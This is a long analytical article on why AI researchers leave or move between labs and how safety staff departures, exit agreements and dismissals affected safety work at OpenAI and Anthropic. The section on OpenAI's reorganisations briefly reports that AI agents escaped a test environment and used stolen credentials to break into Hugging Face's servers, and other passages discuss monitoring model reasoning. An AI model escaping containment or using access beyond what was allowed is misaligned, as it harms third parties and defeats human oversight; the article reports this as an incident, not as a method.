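A resignation statement is more credible if the person gave up a lot of unvested equity, though it may still leave out a quarrel with a manager or a better job elsewhere.

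A lab could test whether a recruit cares about more than her own wealth by letting her choose between $1 million of equity and $800,000 of equity plus $400,000 for a charity she picks. She would give up $200,000 by choosing the second package, whereas she would lose nothing by giving a false answer in a culture interview. The lab would have to make the offer after deciding to hire her and keep her choice from her managers, or ambitious recruits might give up the $200,000 to impress them. If the lab kept records, it could later check whether the people who had given up money stayed longer once their shares had vested.

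## Case histories of moves between labs

No lab has published the results of such a test, but some researchers have moved when money, mission, computing power, control over their work and trusted colleagues did not all favour the same employer. These moves are the most informative because the researchers had to give up one thing they might have wanted in order to get another.

### The founding of Anthropic

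On 29 December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. OpenAI (2020) said that he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Earlier that year OpenAI had launched its first commercial product, which gave customers access to its language models.

Both sides were friendly in public. Sam Altman said he looked forward to years of collaboration, and Amodei had told a staff meeting that everyone shared the goal of safe AI. Amodei's later accounts are much harsher. According to The Decoder, he has said he left because he lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, not because of technical disagreements. Although he led the GPT-3 project, people above him made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. NDTV reported him saying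 that OpenAI talked a lot about building AI the right way but had not convinced him that it was serious. In June 2026 he asked why anyone would argue with people whose vision they don't share and whom they don't trust, according to Business Today (2026).

Neither version is neutral, because both sides had reasons to be polite in 2020 and Amodei now runs a rival that uses its reputation for safety to recruit. But the group's choices support the claim that they left over OpenAI's direction. OpenAI had a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft and the best-known language model. The new company had no model, and its first funding round, in May 2021, raised $124 million. Researchers who mainly wanted computing power would have stayed. Money is harder to rule out as a motive, because founders receive large stakes, but in early 2021 founding a research company with no product was a risky way to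 make money.

Mission and control over the work are almost impossible to separate in this case, because people who start a company to pursue their own idea of safety get both. Merger talks in November 2023 suggest that Amodei objected to OpenAI's leaders more than to the organisation. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger that could have put Amodei in charge of both companies. Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Ilya Sutskever, who was on the board, testified that Anthropic was at first excited by the idea.

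Anthropic originally planned to concentrate on research, but it now earns billions of dollars from its products. Its seven co-founders have stayed together and still jointly control the company. Amodei attributes the company's cohesion to a shared mission, which he discusses with all staff every two weeks in a meeting called the Dario Vision Quest, according to Fortune. The founders' very large stakes are another possible explanation.

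### Meta's superintelligence unit

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. When Mark Zuckerberg announced the unit at the end of that month, he named 11 recruits. Seven came from OpenAI, and others from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Altman told his staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". Zuckerberg said in an interview that the people he was hiring wanted to manage as few people and have as many chips as possible. Meta offered its recruits both chips and very large sums of money, so their acceptance does not show which mattered more.

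Refusals might be more informative, but some of them did not last. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, failed, and then hired its co-founder Daniel Gross, according to Verdict. In the summer of 2025, Meta also approached more than a dozen researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm. Wired reported at the time that none had accepted. Andrew Tulloch then left the lab for Meta in October 2025, after a rumoured Meta bid for the company. By May 2026, seven members of the founding team had gone to Meta, so a count of refusals in August 2025 would have made the lab's staff look unusually loyal.

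In August 2025 two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, returned to OpenAI after less than a month. Rishabh Agarwal, who had come from Google DeepMind, praised the people and computing power at Meta's new unit but left because he wanted to take a different kind of risk. A year later Axios wrote that several of Meta's prized recruits had quickly left, some for OpenAI.

These departures are better evidence of the researchers' motives than their decisions to accept Meta's offers, because leaving so soon usually means giving up most of the package. Meta's money and chips were evidently not enough to keep them, though outsiders do not know what OpenAI offered them to come back.

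Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left in late 2025 after 12 years to found a company that develops world models, which learn to simulate the physical world. Verdict cites reports that he could not pursue this research properly at Meta, which was concentrating on language models. LeCun already had access to Meta's money and chips, so he most likely left to gain control over his research.

### Thinking Machines Lab

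Mira Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and announced Thinking Machines Lab the following February. The company then had about 30 employees, according to Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025), and Contrary Research says that 20 of the company's early recruits came from OpenAI. In July 2025 it raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation.

By May 2026, 13 of the 42 people on the founding team had left, including three of the six co-founders. Seven had gone to Meta, five to OpenAI and one to xAI, according to The American Bazaar, citing Business Insider. If all 42 had started when the lab launched, 69% would still have been there after 15 months. At that pace, about 55% would remain after two years, compared with the 67% that SignalFire found for OpenAI's early recruits.

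The most damaging week for Mira Murati's lab came in January 2026, when Barret Zoph, its chief technology officer and a co-founder, returned to OpenAI with another co-founder, Luke Metz, and a researcher, Sam Schoenholz. Murati told staff that the lab had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct", according to a Core Memory report cited by Kahn and Goldman (2026) in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*. But Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, wrote in a memo that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he was considering leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct. In public, Murati said only that the lab had parted ways with him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026).

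According to The Decoder, Metz and Schoenholz resigned by Slack message during a staff meeting. Two more people left the next day, and four of the five who left that week joined OpenAI.

A former OpenAI researcher who was in touch with the lab's staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". Some offers to founding staff were well into nine figures, paid in cash and stock over several years. The lab's own shares might have become worth more, but they were much riskier.

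Suppose a founding engineer owns 0.5% of the lab, vesting over four years. At the $12 billion valuation, her stake is worth $60 million. After her one-year cliff, $15 million has vested and the other $45 million will vest at $15 million a year. A rival offers her $100 million over four years, or $25 million a year. But the lab is trying to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, which would make her remaining shares worth about $62 million a year. If the lab either raises at that price or stays at its old valuation, she needs only about a one-in-five chance of success for staying to match the rival's offer on average.

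Each prominent resignation makes investors more nervous and hurts the prospects of everyone who remains, so one departure can lead people with no quarrel with the company to leave too. The Decoder reported that investors became uneasy after the January exits. The researcher who spoke to Kahn and Goldman guessed that Simo had seen an opportunity to disrupt the lab's fundraising, but Simo said the hiring had been planned for several weeks.

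Several of the 13 departures came around the time early staff reached their first vesting date, according to Realtid's Swedish report *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival*. A cluster of resignations just after a first vesting date shows that equity delayed them, but not why people wanted to leave. Vesting also can't explain every exit. Tulloch left about eight months after the lab's launch, so he gave up all his shares unless he had started well before the launch or had special terms.

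Computing power and products may also have played a part. Young labs can struggle to get enough chips. Some staff had been frustrated by the lab's unclear product plans, although the former researcher said these problems had recently been resolved. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz joined the part of OpenAI that builds products, which is consistent with product plans having mattered, but they may have joined it simply because Simo, who ran it, recruited them.

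Lilian Weng, another co-founder, said in July 2026 that she was leaving because the stress and workload had gone beyond what her health could sustain and she wanted a more predictable, narrower role. The next day OpenAI confirmed that she was returning to the company to work on using AI to build better AI. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* (2026) points out that this is not obviously a calmer job, but it may still be narrower than running a company. Her departure left only Murati and John Schulman of the original six co-founders.

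Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) argues that founders of AI companies are less tied to their companies than earlier founders were. Many are researchers more than entrepreneurs, and they can often sell some of their shares early. Almost every other AI start-up also looks like a chance to get rich, so unvested shares in one company are less of a reason to stay.

Thinking Machines also recruited well during this period, and its headcount more than quadrupled to over 150. Soumith Chintala, who created the widely used AI software PyTorch, left Meta for the lab and replaced Zoph as chief technology officer. The lab also hired people from xAI, which lost more than 50 researchers and engineers after SpaceX acquired it, according to Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus*. In September 2026 Thinking Machines was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according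 to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026).

### Google DeepMind in 2026

In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and within a day John Jumper left for Anthropic. In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and an employee for 27 years, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found the start-up Discovery Loop. On the same afternoon Demis Hassabis gave up daily control of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, had already left that year to found Ineffable Intelligence, now valued at $5.1 billion.

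Five current and former staff told Nolan that the departures stemmed from a mix of large cash offers from rivals such as Meta and Microsoft, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies that might soon go public. The data company Zeki and its founder, Tom Hurd, also cited tighter rules on publishing, and a former engineer described a shift from research to products. Google DeepMind did not respond to Nolan's questions about Zeki's findings.

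The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review of papers and a six-month embargo on some strategically important generative AI work. Staff found it harder to publish research that exposed weaknesses in Google's products or gave useful techniques to competitors. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and had updated its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

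DeepMind's publishing rules seem a weak explanation for moves to OpenAI or Anthropic, which also keep many of their methods secret, but they could still have removed a reason to stay. Suppose a researcher turned down $1 million a year at a secretive lab to earn $800,000 at DeepMind because DeepMind let her publish. Once DeepMind restricts her papers, she is giving up $200,000 a year for nothing, and the secretive lab becomes the better choice. The biologists in Stern's study accepted a discount of roughly that proportion. If this explanation is right, DeepMind would have had to raise pay after it tightened the rules, especially for people who published a lot. This can't be tested with public data.

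There is more direct evidence for the turn to products. The former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Most AlphaFold2 authors were reassigned, but this was only partly a move towards products, because some went to scientific projects such as enzyme design and nuclear fusion.

A dislike of product work would explain why Dean and Silver founded research companies better than it would explain moves to Anthropic or OpenAI, which also sell products. People who joined those labs may have wanted to work on the leading models, which fits the frustration over Google's position. Low morale is hard to treat as a separate cause because it is also a result of departures.

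The prospect of owning shares in a company about to list probably influenced these moves less than it seems. Someone who joined Anthropic in June 2026 missed its largest gains, since its shares rose only about 40% between May and the November listing. The researchers could not have known the listing price, though, and may have hoped for much more. OpenAI's shares could still rise before it lists.

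Dean's case is the easiest to interpret. After 27 years at Google he presumably did not need the money, and few companies have more chips than Google. Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up scientific progress with AI, had raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people by December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, which cites the Financial Times. That much funding makes leaving Google less of a sacrifice than it once was, even for someone who wants a lot of computing power.

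### Licence-and-hire deals

Shazeer had already resigned from Google once, in 2021, after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped to build. He then co-founded Character.AI. In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired him, his co-founder Daniel De Freitas and about 30 of the startup's roughly 130 staff. The Wall Street Journal put the payment at $2.7 billion and reported that Shazeer's return was widely seen as the main reason for it, but he stayed at Google for less than two years.

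In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays to use a start-up's technology and hires its leading staff without buying the company. The deal can close in days because it usually avoids merger review by competition authorities. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured its deal with Character.AI to avoid that review.

After a licence-and-hire deal, employees who are not hired keep their jobs at a company that has lost its leaders, but they may lose the payout they were working for. Start-up staff typically accept a lower salary in return for shares, expecting to be paid if someone buys the company. These deals can reward the founders and investors without a sale.

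OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, for about $3 billion, but the agreement lapsed in July 2025. Google immediately paid $2.4 billion for a licence and hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and about 40 others. Around 250 people stayed behind. According to press accounts, about half of the money went to investors and half to the people Google hired, while many of Windsurf's recent recruits received nothing. Jeff Wang, who became interim chief executive, later wrote that some staff cried at the meeting where they heard the news.

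Three days after Google's deal, Cognition, another coding start-up, agreed to buy what remained of Windsurf for a reported price of about $250 million. It promised every employee a share of the proceeds and waived their vesting cliffs. Someone with 0.1% of the company would have received $3 million from the OpenAI purchase and about $250,000 from this one, before investors' prior claims. Within weeks Cognition laid off 30 people and offered the other 200 or so a buyout worth nine months' salary if they did not want to work its very long hours.

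The staff left behind at Character.AI fared better. The company kept its users, had new money and continued under new management. But it largely stopped training its own large models, which its interim chief executive said had become too expensive. It built on other companies' models instead, so people who had joined to train models could no longer do that there.

These deals should make a careful recruit value a start-up's shares less, because she now has to consider whether the founders might leave without her as well as whether the company will succeed. She could ask for a contract under which her shares vest if the founders leave. If she cannot get one, a large lab that pays in shares she can soon sell becomes more attractive, which makes it harder for start-ups to recruit.

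### What each case can separate

The table shows how the five factors applied to the people who moved.

| Case | Money | Mission | Computing power | Control over the work | Colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to Anthropic | Risky founders' shares | The main stated reason | Less at first | Much more | A founding group |
| Rivals to Meta | Very large offers | Seldom mentioned | A great deal | Small teams promised | Several from OpenAI |
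| Thinking Machines to OpenAI or Meta | Large offers against risky shares | Seldom mentioned | Probably more | Unclear | Three to OpenAI in one day |
| DeepMind to rivals | Cash, or shares near a listing | Loss of DeepMind's research identity | Probably similar | Unclear | Three from AlphaFold |
| DeepMind to start-ups | Founders' shares | New scientific aims | Less | Much more | Dean and three colleagues |
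| Character.AI or Windsurf to Google | Large payments | Seldom mentioned | More | Less independence | Teams chosen by Google |

Anthropic's founding is good evidence that some researchers will give up computing power for their convictions, though it does not distinguish those convictions from a wish to be in charge. The DeepMind start-ups also help distinguish the desire for control from the desire for computing power. Meta's early leavers show that money and chips together can fail to keep people. Money, computing power and old colleagues all favoured the move from Thinking Machines to OpenAI, so those exits don't show which of the three mattered. The licence-and-hire deals reveal least about motives, because Google decided which staff to invite. They show more about what happens to the people who stay.

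Researchers may also leave a start-up because they lack control over it. H Company, a French lab founded by former DeepMind staff, lost three of its five co-founders over what they called "operational differences". Verdict reports that they probably felt investors had too much say in the company's direction. Researchers who found a company can still lack control over it if they have to raise hundreds of millions of dollars from other people.

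The pull of colleagues is visible in several of these cases but difficult to measure. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz all returned to a company where they had worked before, and Metz and Schoenholz reported to Zoph there. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and within six months moved on to join Murati and other former OpenAI colleagues. In his farewell note, included in *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*, he called the new opportunity "extremely compelling" and thanked the people who had supported him at Anthropic. Friends often want the same work and receive offers at the same time, so moving together does not prove that they moved because of each other.

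These people are a biased sample, because reporters write about Nobel laureates, founders and nine-figure offers. Suppose 200 researchers leave a lab in a year, ten for enormous offers and 190 because of a bad manager, a dull project or a partner's job in another city. If reporters cover all ten big offers and five of the other moves, money accounts for two-thirds of the published cases but only 5% of the departures. People who quietly turn down an offer and stay are even less likely to be covered. Famous moves can therefore show that a motive is strong enough to make someone leave, but not how common that motive is.

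### Whether research slowed

A lab that loses leading researchers might be expected to release weaker models or release them later. Outsiders rarely know the lab's original schedule, so they cannot tell how long a release was delayed.

Thinking Machines kept making progress after the January 2026 exits, though it might have moved faster with all its founders. It released its first model, Inkling, that summer and announced Inkling 2 Small in November. The company said the newer model far surpassed its predecessors and credited improvements at every step of training, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. The departures may have added to the workload of those who stayed. Weng wrote that she felt guilty resting while the lab hurried to finish Inkling, but she did not blame the people who had left.

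OpenAI's record after the Anthropic group left is just as ambiguous. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, nearly three years after GPT-3. Losing several of the people behind GPT-3 may have lengthened that gap, but GPT-4 was also a much larger model that needed more chips and money. Between the two releases, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which made it the industry's best-known company. In 2025, Meta hired at least seven OpenAI researchers only weeks before GPT-5 appeared in August, too late for their departure to have much effect on that model.

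Character.AI is the clearest case of research stopping, but its leaders' departure was not the only cause. Training costs had been rising for some time, which may have been one reason the founders accepted Google's offer. The company's shortage of money could have caused both their departure and the end of the research.

Release dates may also be too crude a measure to reveal a real loss. Azoulay and colleagues found a slowdown of 5% to 8% among the co-authors of scientists who died. If losing a colleague slowed a lab team by the same amount, a model that would have taken six months would arrive one or two weeks late. The loss might affect the team for years, but nobody outside the lab would notice it in the release schedule.

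## Departures of safety staff and the work they left

Release dates are an even worse guide to safety work, because a lab that loses safety researchers may release its models sooner. A lab's capacity for safety work is a more useful measure. That capacity depends on how many safety staff the lab has, how much computing power they get, and whether their leaders can win arguments with the rest of the company. It also depends on early access to new models, outside partners who can check the lab's claims, and a say in decisions such as when to release a model.

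A resignation reduces the number of staff immediately and may weaken the rest later, though the damage can also come first.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher, led it. The company promised the effort a share of its computing power, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

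One source told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the total in the fourth year. If the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, the team might have expected anywhere from 1 to 20 units in its first year. The promise covered only those chips, so it would have amounted to a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company bought more. If capacity had tripled within a year, even 20 units would have been less than 7% of the total.

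About six people who knew the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20% of computing power. The New Yorker put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. So small a share could fit a plan to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, but OpenAI closed the team after ten months. The company could still have kept its promise through other teams that worked on the same problem, though no public figure shows whether it did.

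OpenAI reviewed each team's chip allocation every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between reviews. Kahn's sources said executives routinely rejected Superalignment's requests for extra chips. The team still published research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But one source said the chip shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

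Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members dismissed Sam Altman, staff revolted and Altman returned. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work, though he did not formally resign until May 2024. The sources said he had been the only team member with enough influence to get the team more chips. Another source said the problem had existed from the start.

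If the five were right, losing Sutskever left the team with less computing power for about six months before his resignation appeared on any list of departures. If the other source was right, the team had not received the promised chips even with a co-founder's backing. In both cases the team was struggling before its leaders resigned, so their resignations cannot explain most of what it failed to do.

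Leike left within days of Sutskever. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported that he ended by telling OpenAI's staff he was counting on them to change its culture. In Hirschman's terms, he chose exit and asked his colleagues to use their voice. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs in the company.

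Safety staff left more than one team at OpenAI. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left, including Sutskever and Leike. OpenAI had dismissed two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

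Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, provided the only before-and-after count of its safety staff. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. Goldman named ten people who had left, which gives the estimate some support. Kokotajlo described the exits as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up".

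OpenAI also grew quickly, from about 770 employees in late 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024. If it hired nobody new to work on long-term risks, the share of its staff doing that work fell from about 4% to about 1%. But Kokotajlo's figures don't include new hires, so the true fall may have been smaller. He was also a critic, and because he left before many of the others, he would have known about the later exits only from friends.

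The count also leaves out people who made OpenAI's existing models safer, for example by stopping the models from writing malicious software. Fortune (2024) later wrote that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left, a broader claim than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo said that some members of the disbanded team had been allowed to continue similar work elsewhere in the company. OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

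### Exit agreements and the right to criticise

Until May 2024, OpenAI's former staff had a strong financial reason not to explain why they had left. The company asked them to sign an exit agreement that banned them for life from criticising it. Mentioning the agreement also broke it, according to a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Employees understood that they could lose vested equity if they refused to sign, or if they signed and then criticised the company.

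After two years at her lab, Maya, the hypothetical engineer, had sold some shares and still owned vested shares worth $1.92 million. She would normally keep these if she left, but under terms like OpenAI's, she would have had to choose between keeping them and being free to say why she had left.

Kokotajlo said he had given up his equity to be free to criticise OpenAI. The company later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed, so he may not have lost anything. His choice is still good evidence of his motives, because at the time he expected to lose the money.

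After Vox described the terms, Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to cancel equity. Gizmodo then reported that documents leaked to Vox suggested he had known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers with such terms. Some employees had been given only a week to decide whether to sign.

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units or enforce their promises not to criticise the company or recruit its staff, according to NBC Los Angeles. It also promised to remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. The release from the ban did not apply to people whose agreements bound both sides, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it covered a majority of former employees.

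OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements make departures before and after May 2024 hard to compare. People who left earlier may have kept quiet about safety concerns to protect their shares, so some of the later increase in public criticism could reflect greater freedom to speak rather than a change in why people left.

Withdrawing the agreements did not protect current employees, who could still lose their jobs and unvested equity. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict rules against retaliation and asked whether it followed the same rules itself.

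In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties. His office's announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cited the industry's severance and confidentiality agreements as a reason for the bill. The bill would protect current and former staff and contractors who report certain kinds of misconduct, including breaking federal law on AI, leaving AI technology open to theft, and failing to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety.

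The bill has not become law. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported in November that it was still pending. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure a single senator can block. A draft House bill released in June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would also protect whistleblowers, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. But it would override state rules on AI development for three years.

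California already has a law, SB 53, which since January 2026 has protected employees who assess or manage the most serious AI risks when they report a danger to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. The House draft might suspend parts of that law. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill is designed to protect researchers who take their concerns to a journalist or a private testing organisation.

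### Two resignations from Anthropic

Anthropic had mostly avoided public resignations over safety until 2026. On 9 February that year, Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, announced that he was leaving. NDTV's headline, *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*, exaggerated his role, since he led one of several safety teams.

Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself and at Anthropic, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He gave no examples, and he attributed the peril he described to several connected crises, including AI. Some readers linked his resignation to Anthropic's release of a new model a few days earlier, but nothing he wrote supports that. His team lost its leader, and there is no public evidence of whether its work slowed.

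Jacob Coxon's resignation in September attracted far more attention. His posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and was not a safety researcher.

The former Anthropic researcher accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake for civilisation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He believed Anthropic's staff did understand, but were racing to build the technology first because they thought no rival would be as responsible. Neither company immediately replied to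 Huamani's questions, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflicted.

Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic publicly agreed with part of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said he was speaking for himself and wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems and that the most senior employees were the most worried.

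Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon about the danger, but in the remarks Nolan reports, they did not say that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly or that its staff should leave. Marks said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A person can accept all of this and still decide that a careful lab most needs its safety researchers to stay.

Coxon's departure did not directly reduce Anthropic's safety capacity. If he persuaded other people who train models to leave, safety teams might gain time. If he persuaded safety researchers to leave, Anthropic could become less careful while continuing at the same speed. He addressed his appeal to lab researchers in general, so it could have had either effect.

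The colleagues' replies are some evidence that Anthropic tolerates frank statements about risk from its senior staff, but the evidence is weak because the company has long said publicly that AI could be catastrophic, and its reputation for candour helps it recruit. Its response to a senior employee who publicly objected to a particular model release would be a stronger test of how much disagreement it allows.

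### Reorganisations at OpenAI

Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI in July 2026 after two years as its head of safety systems. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Heidecke had replaced Lilian Weng in 2024, so the post had three holders in about two years.

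OpenAI had given a similar reason for breaking up Superalignment in 2024, saying it was integrating the group more deeply into its research. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took the possible benefits seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model may see it earlier and be able to change it during training, while a separate team may only be able to test the finished product. The drawback is that one executive becomes responsible for both fast progress and safety. If safety staff want three more weeks of tests and research staff want to release now, a disagreement between groups with separate leaders may reach the chief executive or the board. A shared leader can settle it without anyone above her hearing the objection.

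The dispute over whether OpenAI closed its Preparedness team is partly about what counts as a closure. The team assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and given responsibility for each risk to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that it had not disbanded the team and that research leaders for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

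In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks. Constantin added that nobody seemed to have lost a job but that no single team now had the whole picture. Jain may well have it, since all the leaders report to her. The arrangement would matter most for a risk that spans several areas. An AI agent that can both break into a laboratory's computers and plan dangerous experiments might look acceptable to each specialist, and only someone who had read both sets of results would see the problem.

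OpenAI made these changes within weeks of a serious incident in July, when a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, the open-model company, to get information they needed for a task. The timing looked bad, though a company might reorganise its safety work after a failure because the old arrangement had not prevented it. A former senior employee told Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that earlier changes had already reduced safety staff's influence, and that Aleksander Mądry, an earlier leader of Preparedness, had been the only person in a safety role with any real power until OpenAI reassigned him.

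### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an independent nonprofit that tests AI models and investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had worked with other companies on monitorability, or keeping a model's reasoning readable so that people can catch it misbehaving. Zvi, who sides with the three, quotes a commentator who credits them with central roles in both efforts and in a large staff petition.

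Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to The Indian Express (2026), he believed the real reason was his warnings over several months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. In their letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three wrote that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

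Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email inbox. According to Financial Express, she said the company had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. She said she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once. All three also denied being the source of a report in The Information about new OpenAI models whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

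OpenAI rejected their explanation. In a note published on 9 October, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in their letter. They said the decisions had nothing to do with raising concerns, that the company had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it would remain extremely forgiving of mistakes made in good faith.

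The research leaders did not describe the breach, because OpenAI usually keeps employment matters private and they doubted a public argument would settle anything. They praised the three for their contributions to safety and their willingness to challenge ideas. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that the company agreed with them that the whole industry should keep its models monitorable.

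Wang accepts that she opened the email, and Korbak and Balesni accept that they talked to outsiders. The three disagree with OpenAI about whether company rules allowed this, whether something more serious happened, and why the company acted. They know what they did but have a reason to leave out anything embarrassing. OpenAI has more evidence but has released none of it, and an employer can have legal and ethical reasons to withhold it.

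A real breach of the rules would not exclude retaliation, because a company can dismiss one employee for a breach it overlooks in another. To judge whether OpenAI retaliated, outsiders would need to know how it treated people who made similar mistakes but had not criticised it. The company says it is forgiving, and the three say they were following the working norms of the time, but outsiders cannot check either claim without those other cases.

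The three researchers predicted that their dismissals would damage safety work. They wrote that colleagues were afraid to speak and no longer knew which contacts with outside experts the company allowed. Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they asked the company to keep its models monitorable, stay open to the wider field and honor its promise to have outside auditors work inside it.

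OpenAI predicted that little would change. It said that staff argued about safety every day, often very critically, and that it encouraged this. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. A research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes.

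Colleagues' fear depends on what they think could happen to them, not on who is right about the dismissals. Suppose a researcher with $3 million of unvested equity is deciding whether to tell an outside evaluator about a worrying test result. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the company will dismiss her for it, her expected loss is $30,000. If the dismissals raise her estimate to 5%, her expected loss is $150,000. She may then say nothing, even if her managers would have welcomed the disclosure.

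Clear rules would reduce that fear more than general assurances would. The three asked OpenAI to explain exactly how employees may work with outside organisations. Zvi observed that current OpenAI staff had not commented on the dismissals. Their silence is consistent with fear, but also with ordinary discretion about former colleagues in the first few days after a dismissal.

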